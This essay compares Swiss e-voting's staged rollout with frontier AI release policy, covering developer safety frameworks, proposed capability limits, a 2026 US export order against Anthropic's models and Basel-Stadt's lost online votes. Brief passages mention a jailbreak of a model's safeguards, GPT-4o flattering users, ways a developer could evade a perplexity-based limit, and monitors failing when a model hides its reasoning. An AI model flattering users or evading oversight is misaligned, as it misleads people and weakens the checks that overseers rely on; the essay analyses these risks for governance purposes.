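The 48 participating communes contain about 91,000 voters, or 66% of the canton's electorate. The expansion is still legal because residents must register before they can vote online, and the renewed licence's limit of 30% of the cantonal electorate applies to those who register. The canton had about 137,000 resident voters in late 2024, so about 41,000 can register. New registrations would stop only if 45% of voters in the 48 communes signed up. In November 2026, 10,595 people were registered in the whole canton.

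St Gallen reached this position earlier. Its pilot communes had 159,283 resident voters by November 2024, about half the canton's total, but it could admit only 96,409 of them. Before each ballot the canton tells the Chancellery how many voters it wants to include, and the Chancellery grants authorisation only if the number is within the limits.

Graubünden's figures show that the number can mean different things. For February 2025 the canton reported 17,095 residents, which can't be the number registered if only slightly more than a tenth of pilot voters had signed up in September. The figure was probably the number of people living in the pilot communes. The canton could count this way while the total was under the limit, but it won't be able to once the communes contain two thirds of its voters.

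Opening e-voting to 66% is consistent with the limit if the limit is meant to contain damage. An attacker can alter only votes cast online, so the number of people registered is a better measure of the risk than the number who could have registered. But the government emphasised a different purpose in 2022, and opening e-voting this widely is harder to reconcile with that purpose, because residents of 48 communes who can all register to vote online may not see this as a limited trial.

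### Conditions that AI developers set themselves

The leading AI developers began publishing their own conditions in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all identify dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when a model has them.

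OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and reviews the safety case before releasing a model that has reached one. In 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses, a rare example of a rule that considers the scale of use. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

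Developers can release a model below the thresholds to everyone on its first day, and can do the same with a model above them once the required safeguards are in place. There is no equivalent of the Swiss limit on the electorate. This is sensible for the gravest dangers, where limiting the number of users doesn't make the worst case less severe.

A capability threshold is less sensible for harms that grow with the number of users. The GPT-4o update that flattered people in 2025 had no dangerous new ability, so a capability threshold would not have stopped it. A Swiss-style rule could have helped, for instance one that limited an update to 5% of users until testers had cleared it of a listed set of faults. The list would have had to include flattery, which OpenAI had no test for at the time.

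Project Glasswing combined all three kinds of rule, because the permitted number of users depended on both the model's capability and its safeguards. This is probably the right form for AI, since a model's abilities, unlike a voting system's, can change. But when Anthropic stated its condition in June 2026, very robust safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, it published no test for meeting it. When Fable 5 appeared a week later with most cybersecurity work blocked, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met the condition or bypassed it.

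Developers can also change their own conditions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in early 2026. The Swiss also changed their conditions, but made them stricter, after a public consultation in which 25 cantons took part. Unlike AI developers, the cantons had no rivals that might offer e-voting to their residents first.

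### The proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of staged approach. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and raise them over time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase.

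A capability limit is logically close to what the companies' frameworks already require, since both allow a given level of capability only with certain safeguards. But under most of the existing rules, a developer without those safeguards can build the model and hold back its release, whereas under a capability limit it has to wait to build the model. That matters if the model could do harm inside the company or if someone could steal it, because limiting the first release to a small group of customers wouldn't protect against either.

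A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

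loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would be a perplexity that nobody may go below until the safeguards are ready.

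Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can learn from them where the company stands. The response was mostly friendly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quoted Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing. Tenobrus still thought it much better than measuring computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same computation.

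Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures in return and offering to work on shared measures. As Kaplan described the plan, each company would commit not to cross a common limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warned that a complete system of pacing would need to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan also pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

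A developer that had reached the limit could get around it by improving the model through reinforcement learning instead of further pretraining. The final model would become more capable while its official number stayed the same. A developer could also pretrain on an unusual mixture of text, so that the model does worse on the agreed sample than its ability at useful work would suggest.

The number of registered voters is much easier to limit than a model's capability, because registering 50,000 voters differently can't make them look like 30,000. Even so, the Swiss needed rules about whom to count, as the 66% in Graubünden shows. A capability limit would therefore need several measures, including some taken after training is complete. According to Kaplan, Pachocki's plan allows for measurements other than loss.

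The safeguards may be even harder to define than the capability. Swiss law sets out what complete verifiability must achieve, yet experts still needed weeks with the source code to discover that a system lacked it. "Understanding and monitoring" a model is not defined as exactly, so developers could agree on the stages and still disagree about whether a particular developer had met the conditions for the next one.

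### When the system changes between stages

A more basic problem with using Swiss conditions for AI is that a developer often has a new model ready before it has learned much about the previous one. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for nine weeks when the company gave them Mythos 5. When Graubünden goes from 28 communes to 48, by contrast, the new voters will use much the same system as the old ones. The canton's ballots of September and November 2024 were nine weeks apart, so on Anthropic's schedule it would have had a new system for every ballot, and none would have come close to five trials.

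The cost depends on how much the evidence from one model is worth for the next. Suppose testers ran n₀ queries on the old model and n₁ on the new one without a failure, and each old query is worth a fraction w of a new one. The upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly:

3 / (n₁ + w × n₀)

With a million old queries and 100,000 new ones, the result varies widely:

| Value of an old query (w) | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
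|---|---|
| 1 (the models behave alike) | 2.7 per million |
| 0.1 | 15 per million |
| 0 (the old evidence is worthless) | 30 per million |

Nobody knows the right value of w, and it surely differs from one behaviour to another. GPT-4o's flattery is a reason not to assume that w is high. It came from an update to an existing model under the same name, yet the model's behaviour changed enough for users to notice within days.

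Swiss Post also releases new versions of its system, and a redesigned protocol is on the way. The Swiss can cope with these changes because they don't rely only on the system's track record. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) explains the underlying idea, called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable error in the result. The evidence then comes from checks on each count, so it matters much less whether the software has changed since the last vote.

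Swiss e-voting only partly meets the standard set by Bernhard and colleagues, who wanted anyone to be able to verify the count. Switzerland can leave that task to appointed auditors. They also thought that internet voting systems in general provided scarcely any evidence of a correct result. Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that it can be corrected, and they reserved a stronger term for systems that can recover from software errors without a new election. Basel-Stadt's error was in the handling rather than the software, but the canton knew exactly how many votes it was missing and still couldn't count them.

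AI has a similar check only for certain tasks. A program that checks mathematical proofs works equally well whichever model wrote the proof. Most of what people ask of a model, such as advice, summaries or changes to a company's files, has no such check. For those uses, a developer has to rely on past behavior, which may not predict how a new model will behave.

### What carries over to the next model

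Developers can reply that a release involves much more than a model. The company keeps its procedures for vetting customers, its monitoring systems, its staff and what it learned from earlier incidents. Glasswing's partners didn't have to relearn how to report and repair flaws when Mythos 5 arrived. If a stage partly serves to train the organisation, the experience remains useful after the model is gone. Swiss practice supports this reply if Graubünden's old trials counted towards its new licence.

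The reply is strongest for safeguards that don't depend on how the model behaves. A more capable successor still can't contact strangers if it, too, is correctly configured to have no internet connection. Identity checks and the power to close an account also work much as they did for the earlier model.

Other safeguards depend on the model, so a developer has to test them again when the model changes. A filter that caught the old model's dangerous answers may miss the same help in a form the old model couldn't produce. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the new model reasons differently or writes down less of its reasoning. A general release depends most on these safeguards, because the public can't go through the vetting that Glasswing's partners did.

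Procedures can also fail even when neither the model nor the stage changes. Basel-Stadt's first licence after the restart covered eight ballots, more than the five that Article 27a requires. The canton still lost 2,048 votes under the renewed licence. A good record is a reason to trust an organisation with a larger stage, but it doesn't show that the organisation will handle a rare problem well.

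A developer could copy the Swiss division between the two kinds of evidence. The organisation would keep the credit it had earned with earlier models, but each new model would have to pass its own examination before reaching as many people as its predecessors. Developers already do part of this by testing new models before release. However, they rarely release a new model to a small group of ordinary users first, and an update to a popular product can reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

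Swiss Post's redesigned protocol will need a new examination when it is ready, but nothing in Articles 27a, 27f or 27l of the Swiss ordinance requires the cantons to start again with fewer voters. The Federal Council could impose a smaller electorate through the next round of basic licences. Otherwise, residents of all 48 communes in Graubünden could use the new protocol from its first day.

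## Who can refuse the next stage

A condition for growth works only if someone can enforce it when the operator wants to continue. Under the fifth premise, someone other than the operator holds that power. The Swiss federal government has this power by law and has used it against cantons that wanted to continue, although some other halts in the trials were less clearly refusals.

### Four parties that all have to agree

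Each canton decides whether to offer e-voting. No federal authority can make it do so, and the 15 cantons that have offered it all passed their own legislation. A canton may run its own system, use another canton's or hire a company. It needs a basic licence from the Federal Council and, before each ballot, an authorisation from the Federal Chancellery. It also needs a supplier, and Swiss Post is currently the only one.

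Any of the four can prevent an online ballot. The Chancellery has more influence than the two separate permissions suggest, because the Federal Council may grant a basic licence only if the system meets the technical requirements, and the Chancellery writes those requirements and checks compliance with them.

The cantons pay most of the cost. When the Swiss Federal Chancellery explained the 2022 rules, it published the cantons' estimates of 1.2 to 1.5 million francs to restart the trials and another 3.4 to 4.1 million for longer-term improvements. The Confederation, the federal level of government, expected to spend about 1.25 million in the first stage, with examining systems among its main expenses.

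### Why the Confederation took over the examinations

Before 2019, the canton or the system's operator hired the firms that certified it. A paying client wants the certificate, preferably before the next ballot, and an examiner who hopes for more work has a reason to interpret the requirements generously. The Chancellery didn't accuse anyone of doing so, but certified systems had turned out to have serious flaws. The Chancellery now does most of the hiring itself, which makes a refusal harder to avoid because an operator can no longer look for a more lenient examiner.

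The new arrangement soon led to something close to a refusal. In April 2022, after the first round of examinations, the Swiss Federal Chancellery announced that Swiss Post's system was much better but still needed work, some of it substantial. The cantons didn't get their licences until March 2023. Nobody had formally turned them down, but they had to wait almost a year for a system that Swiss Post had already spent years rebuilding.

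### Nine cantons turned down

The clearest refusal came in August 2015, when the Federal Council barred nine cantons, including Zurich, from using their consortium's system in that October's National Council elections because of a flaw in how it protected ballot secrecy. The Council let four other cantons, which used different systems, go ahead. The nine cantons then gave up the consortium.

This satisfies the fifth premise. The operators wanted to continue, someone else refused, and the refusal held even though Zurich is the largest canton and had been one of the three original pilots.

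The refusal came late, however. The consortium had used its system in a federal ballot as recently as June, so the flaw had been either missed or tolerated in earlier checks. Researchers also found that a federal suspension had reduced turnout among voters abroad, and this refusal was probably the suspension they studied.

### The plan that the parties thought premature

The 2019 halt worked differently. The Federal Council wanted to end the trial phase and make e-voting a standard way to vote. In December 2018 it opened a consultation, the stage at which cantons, parties and other organisations comment on a bill before it goes to parliament. Nineteen cantons and the Conference of Cantonal Governments supported the change. Most parties also supported it in principle but thought it was too early. By the time the Federal Council shelved the plan in June 2019, both suppliers were withdrawing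 their systems.

The Swiss government dropped its own proposal to make e-voting permanent, so this was not a case of a regulator overruling an operator. The government dropped it partly because it couldn't have carried out the plan alone. Parliament would have had to change the law, and 50,000 citizens could then have forced a national vote on the change. The parties' doubts therefore mattered a lot. An AI developer, by contrast, needs no new law to move from vetted access to general release.

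Swissinfo's *Plans for permanent e-vote option put to consultation* reported that opponents of e-voting had lost a vote in parliament in 2018 and were preparing a popular initiative for a five-year moratorium. Franz Grüter, an IT entrepreneur and a National Council member for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, led the campaign, which some Greens also supported. The campaigners argued that an attacker could manipulate electronic votes on a scale that would be very hard to achieve with paper. Their initiative would have let parliament lift the ban after five years only if e-voting was as secure as voting by hand and voters could check the essential steps without specialist knowledge.

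Complete verifiability might not pass that last test. Voters can compare the codes on their cards, but they have to trust auditors and cryptographers about the count. Supporters could reply that few postal voters watch the count either, though those who did would understand what they saw. The campaigners stopped collecting signatures in 2020, when no canton was offering e-voting.

The Organisation of the Swiss Abroad had meanwhile submitted a petition asking for e-voting for all Swiss citizens overseas by 2021. Its best argument was that a moratorium would barely affect most residents, who could vote by post, while some citizens in distant countries would go on missing ballots. But setting a deadline doesn't make a system ready, and when 2021 came, the only system on offer was still under examination.

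### A single supplier and a regulator that wants the project to work

In 2015 the Federal Council could reject one e-voting system and approve others. It no longer has that choice, because every canton that offers e-voting uses Swiss Post's system. Rejecting that system would end online voting throughout the country, so officials have a strong reason to look for a fix, an exemption or a temporary measure instead. They can still refuse a single canton because of how it runs its ballots.

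The Chancellery isn't neutral either. It is the staff office of the Federal Council, which made e-voting part of its strategy for digital government. The Chancellery explains verifiability to the public, works with the cantons to relaunch the trials and has argued for more federal money for them. Federal and cantonal officials drew up the reform together, so the cantons helped write the rules that now bind them.

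Three days after Basel-Stadt failed to count its online votes in March 2026, the Swiss Federal Chancellery welcomed the canton's plan for an outside investigation and said it had no concrete evidence that called further trials into question. That may well have been correct, but a regulator with no stake in the project might have waited for the investigation before commenting on further trials.

These conflicts are less worrying because the Chancellery works in public. It publishes the examiners' reports, including the unflattering ones, so an outsider who suspects it of leniency can look up what it knew. Its draft rules were also open to comment, and 25 cantons, eight parties and 29 organisations responded.

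### One company in most of the roles

For a typical frontier AI model, the developer does most of what the Swiss divide among several bodies.

| Task | Swiss e-voting | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Decides whether to begin | Canton | Developer |
| Builds the system | Swiss Post | Developer |
| Commissions the main examinations | Federal Chancellery | Developer |
| Sets the conditions for growth | Federal Council and Chancellery | Developer |
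| Approves the next stage | Federal Council and Chancellery | Developer |
| Earns money from growth | Swiss Post | Developer |

Governments do test models before release, but by agreement with the developers. The US Department of Commerce does this through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements to let the department test their models. Anthropic already had an agreement.

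President Trump built on these agreements in an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough. The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

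Ten days later the Department of Commerce required a licence for two of them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

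The two sides disagree about what followed. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a similar account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws.

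On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Department of Commerce requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
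| 12 June | The order takes effect and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion Legaltech, a company, challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The Department of Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

On 26 June the government approved more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Bove noted that Anthropic had also started with a select group, but this time the group needed the government's approval. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that when the controls ended, the company was still working with the government to widen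 access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

### Whether the order made anyone safer

Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these findings are right, the order kept very little dangerous ability from attackers, who could have used other models.

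But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government presented its evidence to the company verbally and has not published it, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts properly. In 2019, by contrast, the researchers published their attack on the Swiss system, with working examples, so anyone with the right training could check it.

The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

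Anthropic accepted outside refusal in principle. In its statement of 12 June, it supported giving government "the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay earlier that month for such a power and for protection against political favouritism. Even a well-founded refusal would have looked suspicious, because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein found reports that the government had no plans to restrict other developers' models with similar abilities.

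### An export law stretched to fit

The Department of Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials privately tell a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, starting immediately. Officials had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein described the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

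Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with the legal basis for the department's order. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from everywhere. It also cited a better-fitting law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but neither the rule nor the law establishes that using a hosted model counts as exporting it.

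If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. But someone using Fable 5 sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers, without ever receiving the model. American regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

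The government could argue that foreign developers can learn to copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers, a technique known as distillation. A good response from the *Harvard Law Review* essay is that people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with considerable effort, from the version that computers run, yet the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export.

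Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and considered the legal framework plausible on its face. The rules fit the model's weights well, and they might cover answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Justifying a blanket ban on foreign users also required arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't keep those answers from the wrong people, a point the two sides disputed. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, so a court may never settle the question.

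*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that the government, in its letter of 30 June, reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Those commitments include working with the government on the release of future models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a second shutdown. The government may therefore get its way over a future release without sending another letter.

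### What an authority could stop in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a standing power of refusal, but that power applies mainly after release. A developer doesn't need approval to put a general-purpose model on the European market. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. The Act presumes such risk above a certain amount of training computation. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce these duties. It can carry out its own examination of a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

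California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. The law gives no one the power to block a release, so a developer that discloses a danger can still release the model.

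| Authority | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No approval required | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California | Can require disclosure | Can seek fines for violations |
| US government, under the June framework | Can test a model if the developer agrees | No power to withdraw it |
| US Department of Commerce, under export law | Can require a licence for exports | Can do the same, but its power over hosted models is uncertain |

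None of these matches the Swiss requirement for authorisation before every ballot. Acting before release rather than after it matters most for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

### Rules that few people have read

Officials finished the American framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration didn't plan to publish the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who counted as a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing.

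Smaller developers have good reason to complain, because a company that has read the thresholds can plan its next model around them while its competitors have to guess. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published. Sacks had insisted on a voluntary framework because he feared that the biggest laboratories would capture a licensing system and use it to keep competitors out, but a voluntary framework does little to remove that danger if it is secret.

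The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has proposed safeguards for any attempt to restrict a model, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Most of these would be familiar to a Swiss canton, which can read the rules before it applies to run an internet voting trial.

In late September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to further voluntary commitments, including independent audits and safeguards against models gaining unauthorized access to systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December the two sides set their first deadlines, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First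 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Outside auditors are better than none, but if each company chooses and pays its own, it repeats the arrangement the Swiss gave up after 2019. The Swiss version had one advantage, because a canton had to show its certificate to an authority that could refuse the licence. An AI company that receives a bad audit under the accord faces no such authority. The simplest improvement would be for a public body to choose the auditors and receive their reports directly, with the companies still paying.

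Anthropic has proposed part of a common standard, a scale for the seriousness of a jailbreak that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, and how easy the technique is to use and to find. An agreed scale might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about the same technique, but it still wouldn't determine who decides when they disagree.

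### Refusing one developer among several

No rival can offer Swiss voters an unlicensed ballot, so when the Federal Council refuses a canton, online voting doesn't happen there.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. An online ballot needs the agreement of all four Swiss parties. Suppose each has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that the ballot goes ahead is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Now suppose six AI developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has only a 20% chance of deciding to release it. The public gets the ability if any one of them does, and the chance of that is:

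1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

Six cautious companies are thus more likely to release the ability than four fairly willing Swiss bodies are to hold a ballot. The companies' decisions aren't independent, however. They see much of the same evidence, which could lead them all to hold back, but a release by one puts pressure on the others. OpenAI acknowledges this pressure in the escape clause of its framework.

Under these assumptions, a refusal that covers a single developer only reduces the chance from 74% to 67%. If five of the six developers are American and the US government can stop all five, the chance falls to 20%, even though one foreign developer remains free to act. This supports rules that apply to every developer in a country, which Anthropic also asked for after the June shutdown.

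The June order covered only Anthropic. Anthropic said the models that could reproduce the exploit included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American order to Anthropic couldn't have affected Kimi. Attackers and customers could both choose another supplier, so the order may have cost Anthropic business without keeping the ability off the market.

Even with competition, refusal can be worthwhile if someone uses the delay well. Even half a year's head start would let defenders repair many of the flaws that a Mythos-class model can find. One official told Axios that the June restrictions had to last until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps a few weeks. This was a better reason for a temporary halt than the jailbreak, but it would have applied equally to other companies' models with similar abilities.

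A refusal also disrupts users less when there are several suppliers. The Federal Council could turn down the consortium in 2015 partly because Geneva's system and another remained available, and most voters could vote by post anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or those of its competitors. A regulator can therefore refuse one AI developer without depriving the public of AI, but the refusal may not keep a dangerous ability from the public for long, because another developer may offer it.

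### Cantons volunteer too

Someone who favours the voluntary American approach could point out that Swiss cantons are volunteers as well. St Gallen chose to offer e-voting and accept the federal rules, much as six AI companies chose to accept the accord, and the system works without compulsion.

The Swiss system works because only the decision to take part is voluntary. Once St Gallen offers e-voting in a federal ballot, it has to follow the rules and can't hold an online ballot that the Chancellery hasn't authorised. An AI company that joins the accord can ignore a commitment and still release its model. It can also refuse to join and still sell to anyone, whereas a canton that stays out offers no e-voting.

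Cantons also give up less by waiting than AI developers do. Most cantons have no concrete plans for e-voting, and they lose neither revenue nor residents as a result. A developer that holds back a model while its competitors release theirs may lose customers, staff and investors, so it has a much stronger reason to drop a voluntary commitment that starts to harm its business.

One justification for the Confederation's authority over volunteer cantons also applies to AI. Votes from every canton count towards the same national result, so a careless canton could spoil the vote for people elsewhere who never agreed to its trial. An AI developer's customers can likewise harm people who have never used its model, as happened to the maintainer of the open-source project that Mythos 5 attacked.

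The EU's approach is closer to the Swiss one than the American accord is. If a developer sells a model in Europe, the Commission can require it to withdraw the model and can fine it for refusing. A developer can avoid this by not selling in Europe, though staying out of such a large market is expensive. It can then go on releasing its models everywhere else, and harmful use of them in another country can still affect people in Europe.

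## Stopping a stage and undoing its effects

To reverse a stage, an operator may have to end the programme, cut off access to the system, or repair the system's effects on people. Basel-Stadt had to deal with all three at once in March 2026. The sixth premise, that the operator can undo a stage, may hold for the programme and for access but fail for the effects. A canton can close its online ballot box in an afternoon, but it can't restore a lost vote once the result is final.

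### Two passwords on USB sticks

Online votes stay encrypted until the count so that no one can see early how the vote is going. Opening the electronic ballot box takes two passwords. Basel-Stadt kept each password on three PIN-protected USB sticks in case one broke. But if every copy of either password fails, the box can't be opened.

Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a security researcher who ranks first in Swiss Post's reward programme for finding flaws, compares the official statements with the published code. It concludes that the sticks probably held the passwords of the electoral board, the group that oversees the count. The passwords matter at two points, months or weeks apart:

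1. Before voting starts, the board members enter their passwords on a computer. The software derives a pair of keys from them, a public one for locking votes and a secret one for unlocking them, and then wipes the passwords.
2. During the voting period, the servers check each vote and send back the codes that voters compare with their cards. None of this requires the board's passwords, so everything looks normal even if a password is missing.
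3. For the count, the members enter their passwords again, and the software recreates the secret key.

This design makes the key hard to steal, but it also means that no one can recover the key without the passwords. The passwords must have at least 24 characters, including digits and special characters. If each character can be any of about 90 symbols, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible 24-character passwords, so guessing one is infeasible.

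The sticks holding Basel-Stadt's passwords almost certainly failed for a shared reason. The canton had three copies of each of its two passwords, each copy on its own stick. If each stick had a 1% chance of failing at any given ballot, independently of the others, all three copies of one password would fail together once in a million ballots. With two passwords and four ballots a year, the canton could expect to be locked out about once in 125,000 years. It was locked out less than three years after it resumed e-voting.

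That reason could be a faulty batch, a mistake in handling or a deliberate act. Reversemode, without having examined the sticks, suspects that someone with physical access repeatedly entered the wrong PIN, since many sticks of this type erase themselves when that happens. Whatever the cause, extra copies give little protection if they are all the same model and the same people store them in the same place. Under the canton's hardware rules (Staatskanzlei des Kantons Basel-Stadt, *E-Voting Basel-Stadt*, 2025), the managers of electronic voting are responsible for storing the hardware.

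### From the warning to the count

The canton discovered the problem during preparations for the count, three days before voting Sunday.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The canton warns the Federal Chancellery that it may be unable to decrypt the votes |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. | The canton warns the public |
| 7 March, evening | The canton confirms that it can't open the ballot box |
| 8 March | The canton counts the other votes and leaves out 2,048 |
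| 17 March | The cantonal government finds that it violated a voter's political rights |
| 21 March | Last possible date for publishing the result |

Government spokesman Marco Greiner said staff had tried three sticks with the correct code and none had worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Some of those staff had done the procedure many times before.

Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reported that the electronic ballot box held about 1,800 votes, 3.4% of all votes received so far, when the canton warned the public on Friday. The final number was 2,048, so about 250 votes seem to have arrived after the canton had announced that it probably couldn't count them. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), Luca Urgese, a member of the cantonal parliament, asked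 why the canton hadn't closed the site or displayed a warning there. If the site had closed, a voter just across the border in Alsace could still have gone to a polling station on Sunday, as could the 30 residents with disabilities who were entitled to vote online. Closing it wouldn't have helped a voter in Singapore, who no longer had time to post a ballot.

People who had already voted online were in a worse position. One of them asked for replacement papers as soon as she heard about the problem, but the canton told her it was too late. Federal rules allow each person to vote only once. If the canton had handed out paper ballots and then managed to open the electronic box, it might have had two votes from the same person. It could have avoided this by giving up on the electronic votes, but on Friday it still hoped to recover them. Even after the count, it waited the full 13 days allowed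 before publishing the final result, in case someone found a solution.

The 2,048 lost votes were only about 3% of all those cast in the canton. The canton's closest result, on a climate fund, had a margin of 6,658 votes, so the lost votes couldn't have reversed it.

About 10,300 voters abroad were entitled to vote online. Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026) records only 921 voting cards from this group, 902 by post and 19 in person. Since nearly all the missing votes came from abroad, the canton lost more than two thirds of the votes its citizens abroad had cast. Their official turnout was 8.9%, when it should have been about 29%.

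### A violated right and no replacement vote

Article 27j of the Swiss Confederation's ordinance requires cantons to guarantee that "until validation of the result no votes are irretrievably lost". Keeping a vote is little use to the voter if nobody can read it before the result becomes final, though a lawyer might argue that Basel-Stadt hadn't literally lost the votes because it still had them in encrypted form.

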